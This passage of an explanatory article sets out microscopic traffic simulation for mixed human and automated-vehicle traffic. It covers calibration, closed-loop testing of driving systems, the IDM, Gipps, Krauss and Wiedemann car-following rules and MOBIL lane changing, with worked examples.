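# Microscopic simulation of traffic that mixes human drivers and automated vehicles

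## What microscopic traffic simulation is and what it is used to test

Microscopic traffic simulation is the computer modelling of road traffic one vehicle at a time. Each simulated vehicle has a position, a speed and a rule for how its driver behaves. Large-scale patterns, such as a queue at a slip road or a jam that spreads backwards along a motorway, result from the movements of individual vehicles. Macroscopic models instead treat traffic as a fluid with a density and an average speed. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) also distinguishes mesoscopic models, whose particles have a position but no size or mass, and nanoscopic models, which break each vehicle down into coupled parts.

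Traffic engineers have used microscopic models for decades. They now also use them to study automated vehicles, which steer, accelerate and brake under software control, because these vehicles share public roads with human drivers and experiments there are slow and sometimes dangerous. The human drivers in a simulation are also models, so the results depend partly on assumptions about how closely people follow, how late they brake, and whether they treat an automated car like any other.

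### The simulation loop

A simulation advances in short steps, usually of equal length. In each step the program does the same work for every agent, an agent being a simulated road user that chooses its own movement. It looks up what the agent can observe, typically its own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. It passes these numbers to the agent's behaviour model, which returns an acceleration or, in more elaborate models, a short path to follow. The program then updates every speed and position, moves the clock forward and starts again. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, describe this two-way exchange as a requirement for combining any driver model with any simulator. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, write the whole step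 as one line:

$$x_{t+1} = F_\theta(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the traffic at step $t$, $u_t$ represents any control inputs, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, such as the drivers' preferred speeds and the number of vehicles that enter the road.

Four quantities come up often. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a van travelling at 15 m/s, with 30 m of road between the car's front bumper and the van's rear bumper. Those 30 m are the *gap*. The *time headway* is the time the car needs to cover the gap at its present speed, here 30 / 20 = 1.5 s. The *time to collision* (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 30 / (20 − 15) = 6 s. The *penetration rate* is the share of vehicles that are automated, so if 40 of the 200 vehicles on a road are automated, it is 20%.

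Headway and TTC measure different dangers. A car following 5 m behind the van at the same speed has no TTC because it is not closing in, but at 20 m/s its headway is only 0.25 s. Many traffic engineers, however, measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which for a 5 m van changes the 1.5 s above to 1.75 s.

The simulation then runs for one step of 0.1 s, during which the behaviour model makes the car brake at 2 m/s². The car advances 1.99 m and the van 1.5 m, so the gap shrinks to 29.51 m. The car slows to 19.8 m/s and the TTC rises to about 6.1 s. The model computes the next acceleration from these new values.

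The length of the step matters because it can determine how quickly a simulated driver reacts. SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, has a default step of one second, and the driver's reaction time equals the step unless the user changes it. A car at 20 m/s therefore travels 20 m, two thirds of the gap in the example, before its model runs again. Hickert and colleagues found that researchers rarely report such settings.

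### "Mixed" and "heterogeneous"

"Mixed traffic" can mean that some vehicles drive themselves and people drive the rest, as on a road with a penetration rate of 20%. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) prefer the term *mixed autonomy* for this in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Other research, much of it on cities in South Asia, uses "mixed" for streets where cars, buses, motorcycles and rickshaws share the road without keeping to lanes, whether or not any vehicle is automated. "Heterogeneous" also has two meanings. It can refer to this variety of vehicle types or to differences between drivers, such as some following one second behind the vehicle ahead and others two. Separate names avoid the confusion: *mixed traffic* for humans and automated vehicles together, *disordered traffic* for many vehicle types without lanes, and *driver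 heterogeneity* for differences between people.

### Two uses, and why one model may not serve both

In a traffic study, researchers simulate a road with hundreds or thousands of vehicles, raise the share that are automated (the penetration rate), and measure how the flow, the average speed and the number of conflicts change. Conflicts are near-collisions, often counted as moments when the time to collision (TTC) drops below some threshold. The researchers are interested in the combined effect of many automated vehicles, and usually represent each one by a simple rule.

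A function test checks whether one automated driving system can handle simulated traffic, for instance when a car cuts in sharply ahead of it. The simulated vehicle that the system drives is the *vehicle under test*, and all the other agents are the *background traffic*. Road driving alone is not enough for this testing, because it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. According to Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, simulation accounts for 99% of the miles that Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses to evaluate its vehicles.

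A traffic model that reproduces measurements from a real motorway may still represent individual drivers poorly, which is a problem when it is used to test a vehicle. Such models are calibrated, meaning that their parameters are adjusted until the simulation matches measurements, often from roadside detectors that record how many vehicles pass and how fast. Hickert and colleagues compared several automatic calibration methods on a simulated 1.3 km road with an on-ramp, using eight minutes of synthetic data and 400 vehicles. The method that tuned its parameters directly to vehicle counts matched them best, with an error of 3.59, but its speeds were wrong by 18% on average. Another method had a count error of 3.71, a difference well within the scatter between runs, and its speeds were wrong by only 5%. Counts can match even when simulated drivers behave unrealistically, partly because errors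 can cancel. For example, drivers who follow too aggressively can make up for a wrong estimate of how many vehicles want to use the road.

Hu and colleagues examined what this means for function tests. They took half an hour of recordings from an automated car on about 10 km of expressway in Changchun, China, and rebuilt the route in Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator. They then compared default parameters, a calibration to traffic flow only, and their own two-stage method, which matches the flow first and then the behaviour of individual vehicles. All three reproduced headways about equally well but differed on lane changes and cut-ins. The two-stage method's total vehicle-level error was 83.53% lower than that of the flow calibration and 85.22% lower than that of the defaults, which implies that calibrating to flow alone removed only about a tenth of the default error.

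The size of the improvement is somewhat doubtful, because the second stage directly tunes four of the five quantities used to measure error, and the cut-in error reaches 100% as soon as the simulation is off by one cut-in. It is easier to believe that there was some improvement, because there is a plausible mechanism. Hu and colleagues argue that headways depend mainly on traffic density, so a model with the right density also gets headways roughly right. Lane changes also depend on what each driver wants, and flow data contain very little information about that.

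Besides accurate traffic, a function test needs other vehicles to do particular things at particular moments. If the tester wants a car to pull in with 0.8 s of headway, an agent whose rule permits only safe lane changes will never do it. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) criticizes traffic models for producing agents that drive independently and without collisions, which leaves the tester little control over them. Such agents also cope badly with interactions like another vehicle's attempt to merge. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) had already noted that traditional models assume rational drivers who are programmed to avoid collisions.

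None of this makes a traffic model bad for the traffic studies it was built for, but traffic studies and function tests overlap more than their names suggest. An estimate of flow may still be accurate when many lane changes are unrealistic, but a count of conflicts may not be, because a conflict is an event between two individual vehicles. Hu and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a 27% error in reproducing interactions shifted the mobility results by up to 31%, and another in which a 20% error shifted the safety results by up to 135%. The two studies had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a traffic study that reports conflicts needs much of the vehicle-level accuracy that a function test needs.

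### Open loop and closed loop

Engineers can test a planner, the part of an automated driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, without simulating any traffic. In an open-loop test they feed it recorded situations and compare its output with what the recorded driver went on to do. A common score is the average displacement error,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert$$

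which is the mean distance between the planned positions $\hat{y}_t$ and the recorded positions $y_t$ over $T$ time steps. Nothing the planner does changes what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its decision moves the vehicle and the next observation follows from the new position.

If a planner steers 10 cm too far to the left at every step, an open-loop test returns the car to its recorded position in the middle of the lane each time, and the engineer sees what looks like a harmless error of 10 cm. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after 20 uncorrected steps the car is 2 m off course. Open-loop tests can also be too harsh, because they give a low score to a planner that safely overtakes where the human driver stayed behind.

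Closed-loop tests therefore need different scores. The nuPlan benchmark for planners combines progress along the route, comfort, speed-limit compliance and the lowest time to collision into one score, which drops to zero if there is a collision. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the score also drops to zero if the vehicle leaves the road or fails to make progress.

Even when the vehicle under test is simulated in a closed loop, the background traffic may not react to it. In log replay, background vehicles follow recorded paths, so a car behind the vehicle under test will keep coming even if that vehicle brakes. Reactive agents respond to the vehicle under test, using either written rules or, in the case of learned agents, neural networks trained on recorded traffic.

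### Where the detail goes

Geller and colleagues report that function tests usually combine a detailed model and a complex driving function for the vehicle under test with simplified agent models for the other road users. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses two programs. CarMaker, which comes from vehicle-dynamics engineering, runs the driving functions, the sensor models and a physical model of the car accurate enough to simulate skids and emergency braking, while Vissim generates the surrounding traffic.

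Computing time explains much of this. Hu and colleagues report that a single automated-vehicle model can take between 0.035 and 0.9 s to compute each 0.1 s step. An hour of simulated driving has 36,000 steps, so one vehicle takes between 21 minutes and nine hours to simulate. That is too slow for repeated runs with several hundred vehicles.

The main tools reflect the same split, and they differ in what moves the background vehicles:

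- **SUMO** simulates whole road networks. A car-following rule, by default one that Stefan Krauss devised in the 1990s, sets each vehicle's speed, and a second rule handles lane changes.
- **Vissim** does similar work commercially. Its vehicles follow rules based on Rainer Wiedemann's theory that drivers respond only when a change in distance or speed crosses a threshold of perception.
- **CARLA** is an open-source simulator built on a game engine, which can produce camera and laser-scanner data for a complete driving system. Its background cars keep to their lanes under simple rules, or repeat recorded movements.
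- **nuPlan** draws on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. The other vehicles replay their recorded paths or, in its reactive mode, adjust their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule published in 2000.

Rahmani and colleagues think the classic rules capture aggregate patterns such as congestion but are poor at reproducing how much real drivers vary and adapt, and they consider this the weak point of current tools.

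### How often the other road users are the concern

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the *reality gap*, the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart. The largest group, 109 studies, concerns the realism of the scenario and its road users, followed by 105 studies on perception. Of the 109, 50 deal with the realism of the surrounding traffic, making it the second most common specific target after camera perception, which has 56.

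A second count in the same survey gives a lower figure. When Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the studies by the broad aspect of the gap, the behaviour of traffic participants was the only aspect in 15 studies and one of several in another 21, or 36 in total. The categories overlap, and at least one study on traffic behaviour is classified under "scenario". Depending on the count, between 15% and 21% of the studies address the behaviour of other road users. Nearly all of this research concerns function tests. CARLA appears in 45 of the studies and SUMO in only 12, and the search terms would have missed most work on traffic flow.

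These publication counts don't measure how much unrealistic traffic affects test results, which it could distort in either direction. Background drivers who are too polite and never cut in give *false confidence*, because the system passes in simulation and then fails on the road. Drivers who behave more erratically than real ones cause *false alarms*, and engineers spend time on failures that would not happen on a real road. To tell which is happening, a study has to trace how a discrepancy in the simulated traffic changes the system's response, and how that response changes the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 235 studies do that.

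## Rules for following another vehicle and for changing lanes

Two rules mainly determine whether simulated drivers are too polite or too erratic. A car-following rule sets how a vehicle speeds up and slows down behind the one ahead, which traffic engineers call the *leader*. A lane-change rule sets when the vehicle changes lanes. The main car-following rules are the Intelligent Driver Model, Wiedemann's rule and Krauss's rule, which builds on an older one by Peter Gipps.

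### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

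Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed, which is positive when the driver is faster than the leader. The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment. The rest are parameters, and the last column gives plausible values for a motorway driver:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
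| $T$ | desired time headway | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how late the acceleration fades | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. This driver accelerates at 1 m/s² from a standstill and at 0.87 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s, and stops accelerating at 33.3 m/s. The last term, which describes braking, grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the real gap, so it is negligible when the real gap is much larger.

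The desired gap also has three parts. The minimum gap $s_0$ matters mostly in queues, and $vT$ is the distance covered in the desired headway. The third part matters only when the two vehicles have different speeds, and it makes the driver brake early enough for a slower vehicle.

In steady traffic nobody accelerates and nobody closes in, so $dv/dt$ and $\Delta v$ are both zero. The desired gap is then $s_0 + vT$, and the equation becomes

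$$\left(\frac{s_0+vT}{s}\right)^2 = 1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}$$

At 20 m/s the numerator is 2 + 30 = 32 m and the denominator is 0.933, so the steady gap is about 34 m. The gap is longer than 32 m because at 32 m the braking term would be 1 m/s², slightly more than the 0.87 m/s² at which the driver would otherwise accelerate.

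This effect becomes large near the desired speed. At 30 m/s, a driver whose desired headway is 1.5 s keeps a steady gap of about 80 m, which is a headway of 2.7 s. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, consider this a defect in a real cruise-control system, because a driver who sets a headway should get it. They add that some people do drop back when they are close to their desired speed, and the original equation is more realistic for those drivers. Their modified version brings the gap back to 47 m without any new parameters. A related flaw is that a driver who enters a zone where the desired speed halves would brake at 15 times $a$. To fix this, *Agents for Traffic Simulation* replaces the free-road term above the desired speed with one that never exceeds comfortable braking.

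The braking term works as follows when a driver approaches something stationary, such as a queue. Without the steady-state parts, the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{b_{\text{kin}}^2}{b}, \qquad b_{\text{kin}} = \frac{v^2}{2s}$$

where $b_{\text{kin}}$ is the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. If that is more than the comfortable value $b$, the driver brakes harder than necessary, and the situation eases. If it is less, the driver brakes gently at first and more firmly later. Both cases drift towards $b$. For a driver at 15 m/s who sees a light turn red 60 m ahead, $b_{\text{kin}}$ is 1.9 m/s². With $b$ = 1 m/s² this driver initially brakes at 3.5 m/s², and with $b$ = 4 m/s² at only 0.9 m/s². A low comfortable value therefore describes someone who brakes early, and a high one someone who leaves it late.

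### Safe-speed models: Gipps and Krauss

Gipps, who published his model in 1981, started from a different question: how fast can a driver go and still stop if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill? The textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, from Traffic Flow Dynamics, derives a simplified version. Both vehicles brake at the same constant rate $b$, and the follower reacts after a delay $\Delta t$. A leader at speed $v_l$ travels another $v_l^2/2b$ before it stops. The follower travels $v\Delta t$ before braking and $v^2/2b$ while braking. If at least $s_0$ must remain between them at the end, the gap has to satisfy

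$$s \ge s_0 + v\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b}$$

The highest speed that meets this condition is the safe speed:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\Delta t + \sqrt{b^2\Delta t^2 + v_l^2 + 2b(s-s_0)}$$

At each step the driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the desired speed, the speed reached by accelerating at $a$ for one step, and the safe speed. With the example values and $\Delta t$ = 1.5 s, a driver at 20 m/s settles at a gap of 32 m.

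In the Gipps model, $\Delta t$ is the reaction time, the length of the simulation step and the headway in steady traffic, so a modeller who wants slower reactions also gets longer gaps. The IDM separates headway from reaction time, but its reaction time is zero unless the modeller adds one. The Gipps braking rate $b$ is also a compromise. If it is the hardest possible braking, drivers brake fully every time they brake. If it is comfortable braking, a driver can run into a leader who brakes harder. In ordinary driving the acceleration jumps between $a$, zero and $-b$, which Traffic Flow Dynamics describes as excessively robotic.

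Krauss's model, from 1997, keeps the safe speed and adds imperfection. The driver first works out the lowest of the three speeds, $v_{\text{des}}$, and then falls short of it by a random amount:

$$v(t+\Delta t) = \max\left[0,\; v_{\text{des}} - \varepsilon\, a\,\Delta t\,\eta\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that changes at each step, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a step of 1 s, the driver ends up as much as 0.5 m/s below the intended speed. The error only ever makes the driver slower, so it does not endanger the safe gap.

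Sources disagree on how much the randomness matters. Treiber and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the Gipps and Krauss models produce no traffic instabilities without random fluctuations. But *Traffic Flow Dynamics* describes a simulation in which a simplified Gipps model with no random term produced growing stop-and-go waves. Vehicles merging from an on-ramp caused the disturbances in that simulation.

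### Wiedemann's perception thresholds

The IDM driver responds to any change in gap or speed, however small, whereas the driver in Wiedemann's 1974 theory responds only once the change is noticeable. PTV Group's *Driving states in the traffic flow model according to Wiedemann*, a page of the Vissim manual, describes four states. In *free driving*, the leader has no influence. In *approaching*, the driver has noticed a slower vehicle and slows to match its speed by the time the gap reaches the desired safety distance. In *following*, the driver makes no conscious effort to speed up or slow down, and the speed difference fluctuates around zero. In *braking*, the gap has fallen below the safety distance, perhaps because a third vehicle has pulled in between, and the driver brakes at a medium to high rate. The driver changes state on crossing a threshold that depends on the distance and the speed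 difference.

Vissim has two versions. PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 99 model parameters* gives the safety distance in the newer one as

$$d_{\text{safe}} = CC0 + CC1\cdot v$$

where $CC0$ is the standstill distance and $CC1$ a time gap. A further parameter, $CC2$, is the extra distance the driver tolerates before deliberately closing up, 4 m by default. With a standstill distance of 2 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, a driver at 20 m/s drifts between 32 and 36 m behind the leader, whereas the IDM driver would sit at 34.3 m. The drift has a cycle. The driver slowly closes in until the speed difference becomes noticeable, eases off slightly, falls back until the growing gap becomes noticeable, and gently speeds up again. The typical acceleration in this phase is 0.25 m/s².

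The smallest speed difference a driver notices increases with the distance to the vehicle ahead. In *Leader-Follower Identification with Vehicle-Following Calibration for Non-Lane-Based Traffic* (2024), this threshold is a constant plus $(CC6/17000)\cdot d^2$, where $d$ is the distance in metres and $CC6$ = 11.44. The second term is 0.27 m/s at 20 m and 1.08 m/s at 40 m.

The older version, Wiedemann 74, has a safety distance that grows with the square root of the speed:

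$$d = ax + (bx_{\text{add}} + bx_{\text{mult}}\cdot z)\sqrt{v}$$

According to PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 74 model parameters*, the default values are 2 m for $ax$, 2 for $bx_{\text{add}}$ and 3 for $bx_{\text{mult}}$. The random number $z$ varies around 0.5 to represent differences between drivers. At 20 m/s the average distance is 17.7 m, and about two thirds of drivers keep a distance within 2 m of that. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Vissim Calibration* recommends the older version for urban streets and the newer one mainly for freeways. It also recommends that modellers change only the standstill distance, the time gap and the tolerated extra distance when they adjust the newer version.

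The evidence for fixed thresholds is disputed, though the psychology behind them sounds plausible. *Empirical basis for car-following theory development* reports car-following data that do not support them. It acknowledges another analysis that claims to find them, but interprets that analysis's results differently. The same data are also hard to reconcile with the assumption in the IDM and the safe-speed models that drivers tend towards one preferred gap at each speed. They do not favour or rule out any particular formula for acceleration.

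### When another car cuts in

All of these rules produce similar driving in a steady queue. They separate when the gap changes abruptly. Suppose the IDM driver from the example is travelling at 20 m/s with the usual 34 m gap, and a car doing 15 m/s moves in 15 m ahead. The desired gap jumps to

$$s^* = 2 + 30 + \frac{20 \times 5}{2\sqrt{1 \times 1.5}} = 32 + 40.8 = 72.8\ \text{m}$$

and the acceleration becomes

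$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 1 - 0.13 - \left(\frac{72.8}{15}\right)^2 \approx -22.7\ \text{m/s}^2$$

According to Traffic Flow Dynamics, emergency braking reaches at most about 10 m/s² on a dry road, about 6 m/s² on a wet road and less than 2 m/s² on ice. The formula therefore gives a deceleration more than twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

Braking that hard is unnecessary. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the follower only has to lose 5 m/s within 15 m, which takes a deceleration of 5²/(2 × 15) = 0.83 m/s². Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, attribute the overreaction to the braking term, which is designed to prevent a crash even if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as possible to a standstill. Human drivers normally trust that this will not happen. Many of them follow at headways well below one second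 without crashing, which would be impossible if every leader made an emergency stop.

The formula makes matters worse by adding the steady gap of 32 m to the 40.8 m for the closing speed before squaring the sum. Squared separately, the two parts would contribute 4.6 and 7.4 m/s². The other 11.6 m/s², about half the braking, comes from multiplying them together, even though each part is reasonable on its own. The closing-speed part also contains $v\,\Delta v$, whereas the braking needed behind a leader at constant speed depends on $\Delta v^2$. The two are equal for a stationary obstacle, but here $v\,\Delta v$ is four times $\Delta v^2$.

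A simulated driver can brake hard when a car merges ahead, even without a speed difference. Traffic Flow Dynamics gives an example in which two cars travel at 72 km/h and a merging car halves the steady gap. The IDM driver brakes at 2.8 m/s² and the Gipps driver at 0.9 m/s².

The simplest remedy is to cap the braking at a physical limit, often 8 m/s². In the example, the follower then brakes at the limit for about 0.4 s, slowing to 17 m/s, and then eases off. The cap also helps in a function test, because without it a background car can avoid collisions that no real car could, and a vehicle under test that cuts in recklessly may pass.

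Kesting and colleagues went further and changed the model. They first calculate the braking that would be just enough if neither vehicle changed its acceleration over the next few seconds, $a_{\text{CAH}}$, where CAH stands for *constant-acceleration heuristic*. For a leader at constant speed this is simply $-\Delta v^2/2s$. Whenever the IDM brakes harder than that, they replace its value with

$$a_{\text{new}} = c\,a_{\text{mild}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{IDM}}, \qquad a_{\text{mild}} = a_{\text{CAH}} - b\tanh\frac{a_{\text{CAH}}-a_{\text{IDM}}}{b}$$

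The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, so the milder value $a_{\text{mild}}$ is never more than $b$ below $a_{\text{CAH}}$. The *coolness factor* $c$ is usually 0.99, which leaves a weight of 1% on the IDM value. This small weight stops the driver from becoming careless at very small gaps. In the example, $a_{\text{mild}}$ is −0.83 − 1.5 = −2.33 m/s², and the total acceleration is about −2.5 m/s².

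With the same parameters and the same cut-in, the choice of rule alone gives these initial values:

| Rule | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| IDM | 22.7 |
| IDM with a physical cap | 8.0 |
| Gipps, averaged over its first 1.5 s step | 3.9 |
| Enhanced IDM of Kesting and colleagues | 2.5 |
| Minimum to avoid a collision at constant leader speed | 0.8 |

How much the choice of car-following model matters depends on what the simulation measures. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car merging 10 m ahead of another, with both travelling at 80 km/h. The following driver braked at the 8 m/s² cap under the ordinary IDM but never harder than 2 m/s² under the enhanced model. However, the driver's lowest speeds were 68 and 69 km/h. The choice of model would therefore hardly affect a study of travel times, but in a study of hard braking it would determine whether this merge counted as an emergency.

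The enhanced model still brakes hard when there is real danger. In a second simulation, the following car was 30 km/h faster, again with a 10 m gap. Both drivers started braking near the limit. The IDM driver kept braking that hard for nearly the whole manoeuvre and came within 5.5 m of the car ahead, while the enhanced-model driver soon eased off and came within 4 m. Engineers have since run a version of the enhanced model in test cars.

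### Gap acceptance

Simulators usually model a lane change as two decisions. *Modeling Integrated Lane-Changing Behavior* describes these as the decision to consider a change and the decision to carry it out. It also separates *mandatory* changes, which a driver has to make to stay on the route or leave a lane that ends, from *discretionary* changes, which a driver makes only to improve driving conditions.

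Most models use *gap acceptance* for the second step. The driver changes lanes only if the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane both exceed a critical size. If the critical gap is one second of headway and everyone travels at 20 m/s, the driver needs more than 20 m both in front and behind.

Vissim takes the critical gap from its car-following model, as PTV Group's *Decision models for lane changes* describes. For a discretionary change, it computes the desired safety distance for the driver changing lanes and for the one who will be behind, and multiplies both by a reduction factor. With a safety distance of 32 m and a factor of 0.6, a gap of about 19 m is enough. For a mandatory change, it limits how hard the two drivers may have to brake, depending on how close the driver changing lanes is to the last point at which the change is possible. The lane change takes 3 s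 by default.

A critical gap that does not depend on relative speed is too crude. Twenty metres may be ample if the vehicle behind is slower but far too little if it is approaching at 10 m/s. Treiber and Kesting therefore consider a gap based on speed alone, without speed differences, insufficient.

### MOBIL

They instead use MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), which has no gap rule of its own. For each affected vehicle, it runs the car-following model twice, once for the current traffic and once as if the lane change had already happened, and compares the accelerations.

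The first condition protects the driver who will be behind:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the acceleration of the new follower after the change, and $b_{\text{safe}}$ is a limit of about 4 m/s². The second condition decides whether the change is worthwhile:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript $c$ refers to the driver considering the change, $n$ to the new follower and $o$ to the old one, and the tilde marks values after the change. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents changes that bring almost no advantage. The *politeness factor* $p$ is the weight the driver gives to the two followers' gains and losses, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them equally with the driver's own. Typical values lie between 0 and 0.5, and Treiber and Kesting note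 that most other lane-change models correspond to $p$ = 0.

Suppose everyone travels at 20 m/s with the example parameters, and all cars are 5 m long. The driver is 32 m behind a van. In the next lane there is space for a 60 m gap ahead and a 20 m gap behind. The old follower is at the steady gap of 34.3 m. The IDM then gives:

| Vehicle | Gap before → after (m) | Acceleration before → after (m/s²) | Change |
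|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changing lanes | 32 → 60 | −0.13 → 0.59 | +0.72 |
| New follower | 85 → 20 | 0.73 → −1.69 | −2.42 |
| Old follower | 34.3 → 71.3 | 0.00 → 0.67 | +0.67 |

The lane change meets the safety condition, because the new follower brakes at 1.69 m/s², well within the limit of 4 m/s². The neighbours lose a combined 1.75 m/s² of acceleration. If the driver is purely selfish ($p$ = 0), the result is 0.72 m/s², which exceeds the threshold, so the driver changes lanes. The driver also changes lanes at $p$ = 0.2, where the result is 0.37 m/s², but not at $p$ = 0.5, where it is −0.16 m/s². The decision switches at a politeness factor of about 0.3, so two modellers who both choose typical values can get opposite decisions from the same traffic.

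MOBIL calculates accelerations with the car-following model, so it shares that model's faults. With the IDM and a limit of 4 m/s² on the new follower's braking, a driver may pull in ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s only if the gap is at least 14.5 m when the speeds are equal, or 33 m when the driver is 5 m/s slower. The cut-in at 15 m from the earlier example would therefore never occur, because the new follower's calculated braking is 22.7 m/s². If the followers use the enhanced model of Kesting and colleagues, the calculated braking is 2.5 m/s² and MOBIL permits the same manoeuvre. The choice of car-following model therefore affects which lane changes occur in the simulation and which situations a vehicle under test will meet.

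*Agents for Traffic Simulation* also applies the safety condition to traffic lights, by treating a light as a stationary vehicle. A driver at 50 km/h who is 50 m away when the light turns amber would have to brake at 3.6 m/s². The driver stops if the braking limit is 4 m/s² but carries on if it is 2 m/s².

### What the rules leave out

These models assume that a driver responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. Real drivers also look through that vehicle's windows and respond to brake lights further up the road. Vissim is a partial exception, because its drivers take several vehicles ahead into account, as PTV Group's *Operating principles of the car following model* explains.

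Drivers in the IDM and the Gipps model also know the gap and the speed difference exactly at every time step, and the IDM has no reaction time. Traffic Flow Dynamics therefore describes the plain IDM as closer to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set headway using radar, than to a human driver. If a modeller uses the IDM for both human drivers and automated vehicles in a mixed-traffic study, the two groups differ only in their parameter values, and the simulated human drivers already have some of the advantages that the study is supposed to measure.

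Car-following rules don't account for vehicles in adjacent lanes. A human driver who sees another car signal or drift towards the lane marking may slow down before it moves over. A simulated vehicle using the IDM responds only once the other car becomes its new leader, when the gap ahead shrinks suddenly within one time step. Many simulations make this more abrupt by moving the car across instantly, whereas a real lane change takes 3 to 5 s, according to notes on simulation from TU Berlin.

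MOBIL drivers also do not negotiate. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* divides a lane change into a strategic stage, in which the route determines the lane, a tactical stage, in which the driver prepares by adjusting speed and others may make room, and an operational stage, in which the driver decides whether to go now. MOBIL covers only the operational stage. A polite MOBIL driver may refrain from pulling out, but the driver in the next lane will not slow down to open a gap, and neither can edge over to test the other's intentions. At a busy on-ramp, this can leave a car waiting for a gap that a human driver would have obtained by prompting someone to make room. Some simulators compensate by relaxing the safety condition as the lane change becomes more urgent.

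Data that would correct these omissions are hard to obtain. TU Delft's *Lateral driving behaviour*, a set of lecture slides, points out that observers see lane changes but not the reasons for them. A recording of a driver staying in lane looks the same whether the driver had no wish to change lanes or wanted to but found no gap.

### The patterns the rules still reproduce

Despite these omissions, simple rules produce realistic jams. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* describes a simulation of a busy ring road in which one lane change grows into a stop-and-go wave. The lane change leaves the next driver with a short gap, so that driver brakes to restore it. Each driver behind responds a little later and has to brake a little more than the one ahead, until one stops. Cars at the front of the jam pull away slowly while others arrive at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

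Such waves travel backwards at about 15 km/h on real motorways, and the models come close to this speed. In the Gipps model, a stationary car and the gap ahead of it occupy about 7 m, and each driver sets off about 1.5 s after the one in front. The front of the jam therefore moves back 7 m every 1.5 s, or about 17 km/h. This speed depends only on vehicle length, standstill gap and headway, so a rule with realistic values for all three can still handle a cut-in badly.

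Treiber and colleagues tested the IDM on recordings from three German motorways, with examples from about 100 traffic breakdowns. They gave the simulation only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends of each stretch, which was up to 13 km long, and withheld data from as many as eight detectors in between. By varying one parameter, the headway, to represent bottlenecks, they qualitatively reproduced every type of congestion they had observed, including isolated moving jams and oscillating queues behind a bottleneck. However, the simulated waves follow each other too closely, a fault that Treiber and Kesting also report. Waves in the simplified Gipps model are 1 to 1.5 km apart, compared with 1.5 to 3 km on real roads.

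The IDM also reproduces the *capacity drop*, the fall in the number of vehicles that get through a bottleneck once a queue has formed. The drop is about 300 vehicles per hour, or 15%, in the simulation in Traffic Flow Dynamics, and typically about 20% on real roads.

Lane-change rules can be even cruder and still produce realistic aggregate traffic. The TU Berlin notes describe rules that move cars across in a single step and make them change lanes far too often when both lanes are equally busy, yet still reproduce the correct relation between traffic density and flow. Hu and colleagues likewise found that Vissim was more realistic for aggregate traffic than for individual vehicles.

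Aggregate results are robust to the form of the rule but very sensitive to one of its parameters. In models with a fixed headway, such as the simplified Gipps model, the highest possible flow in a lane is

$$Q_{\max} = \frac{1}{T + (l+s_0)/v_0}$$

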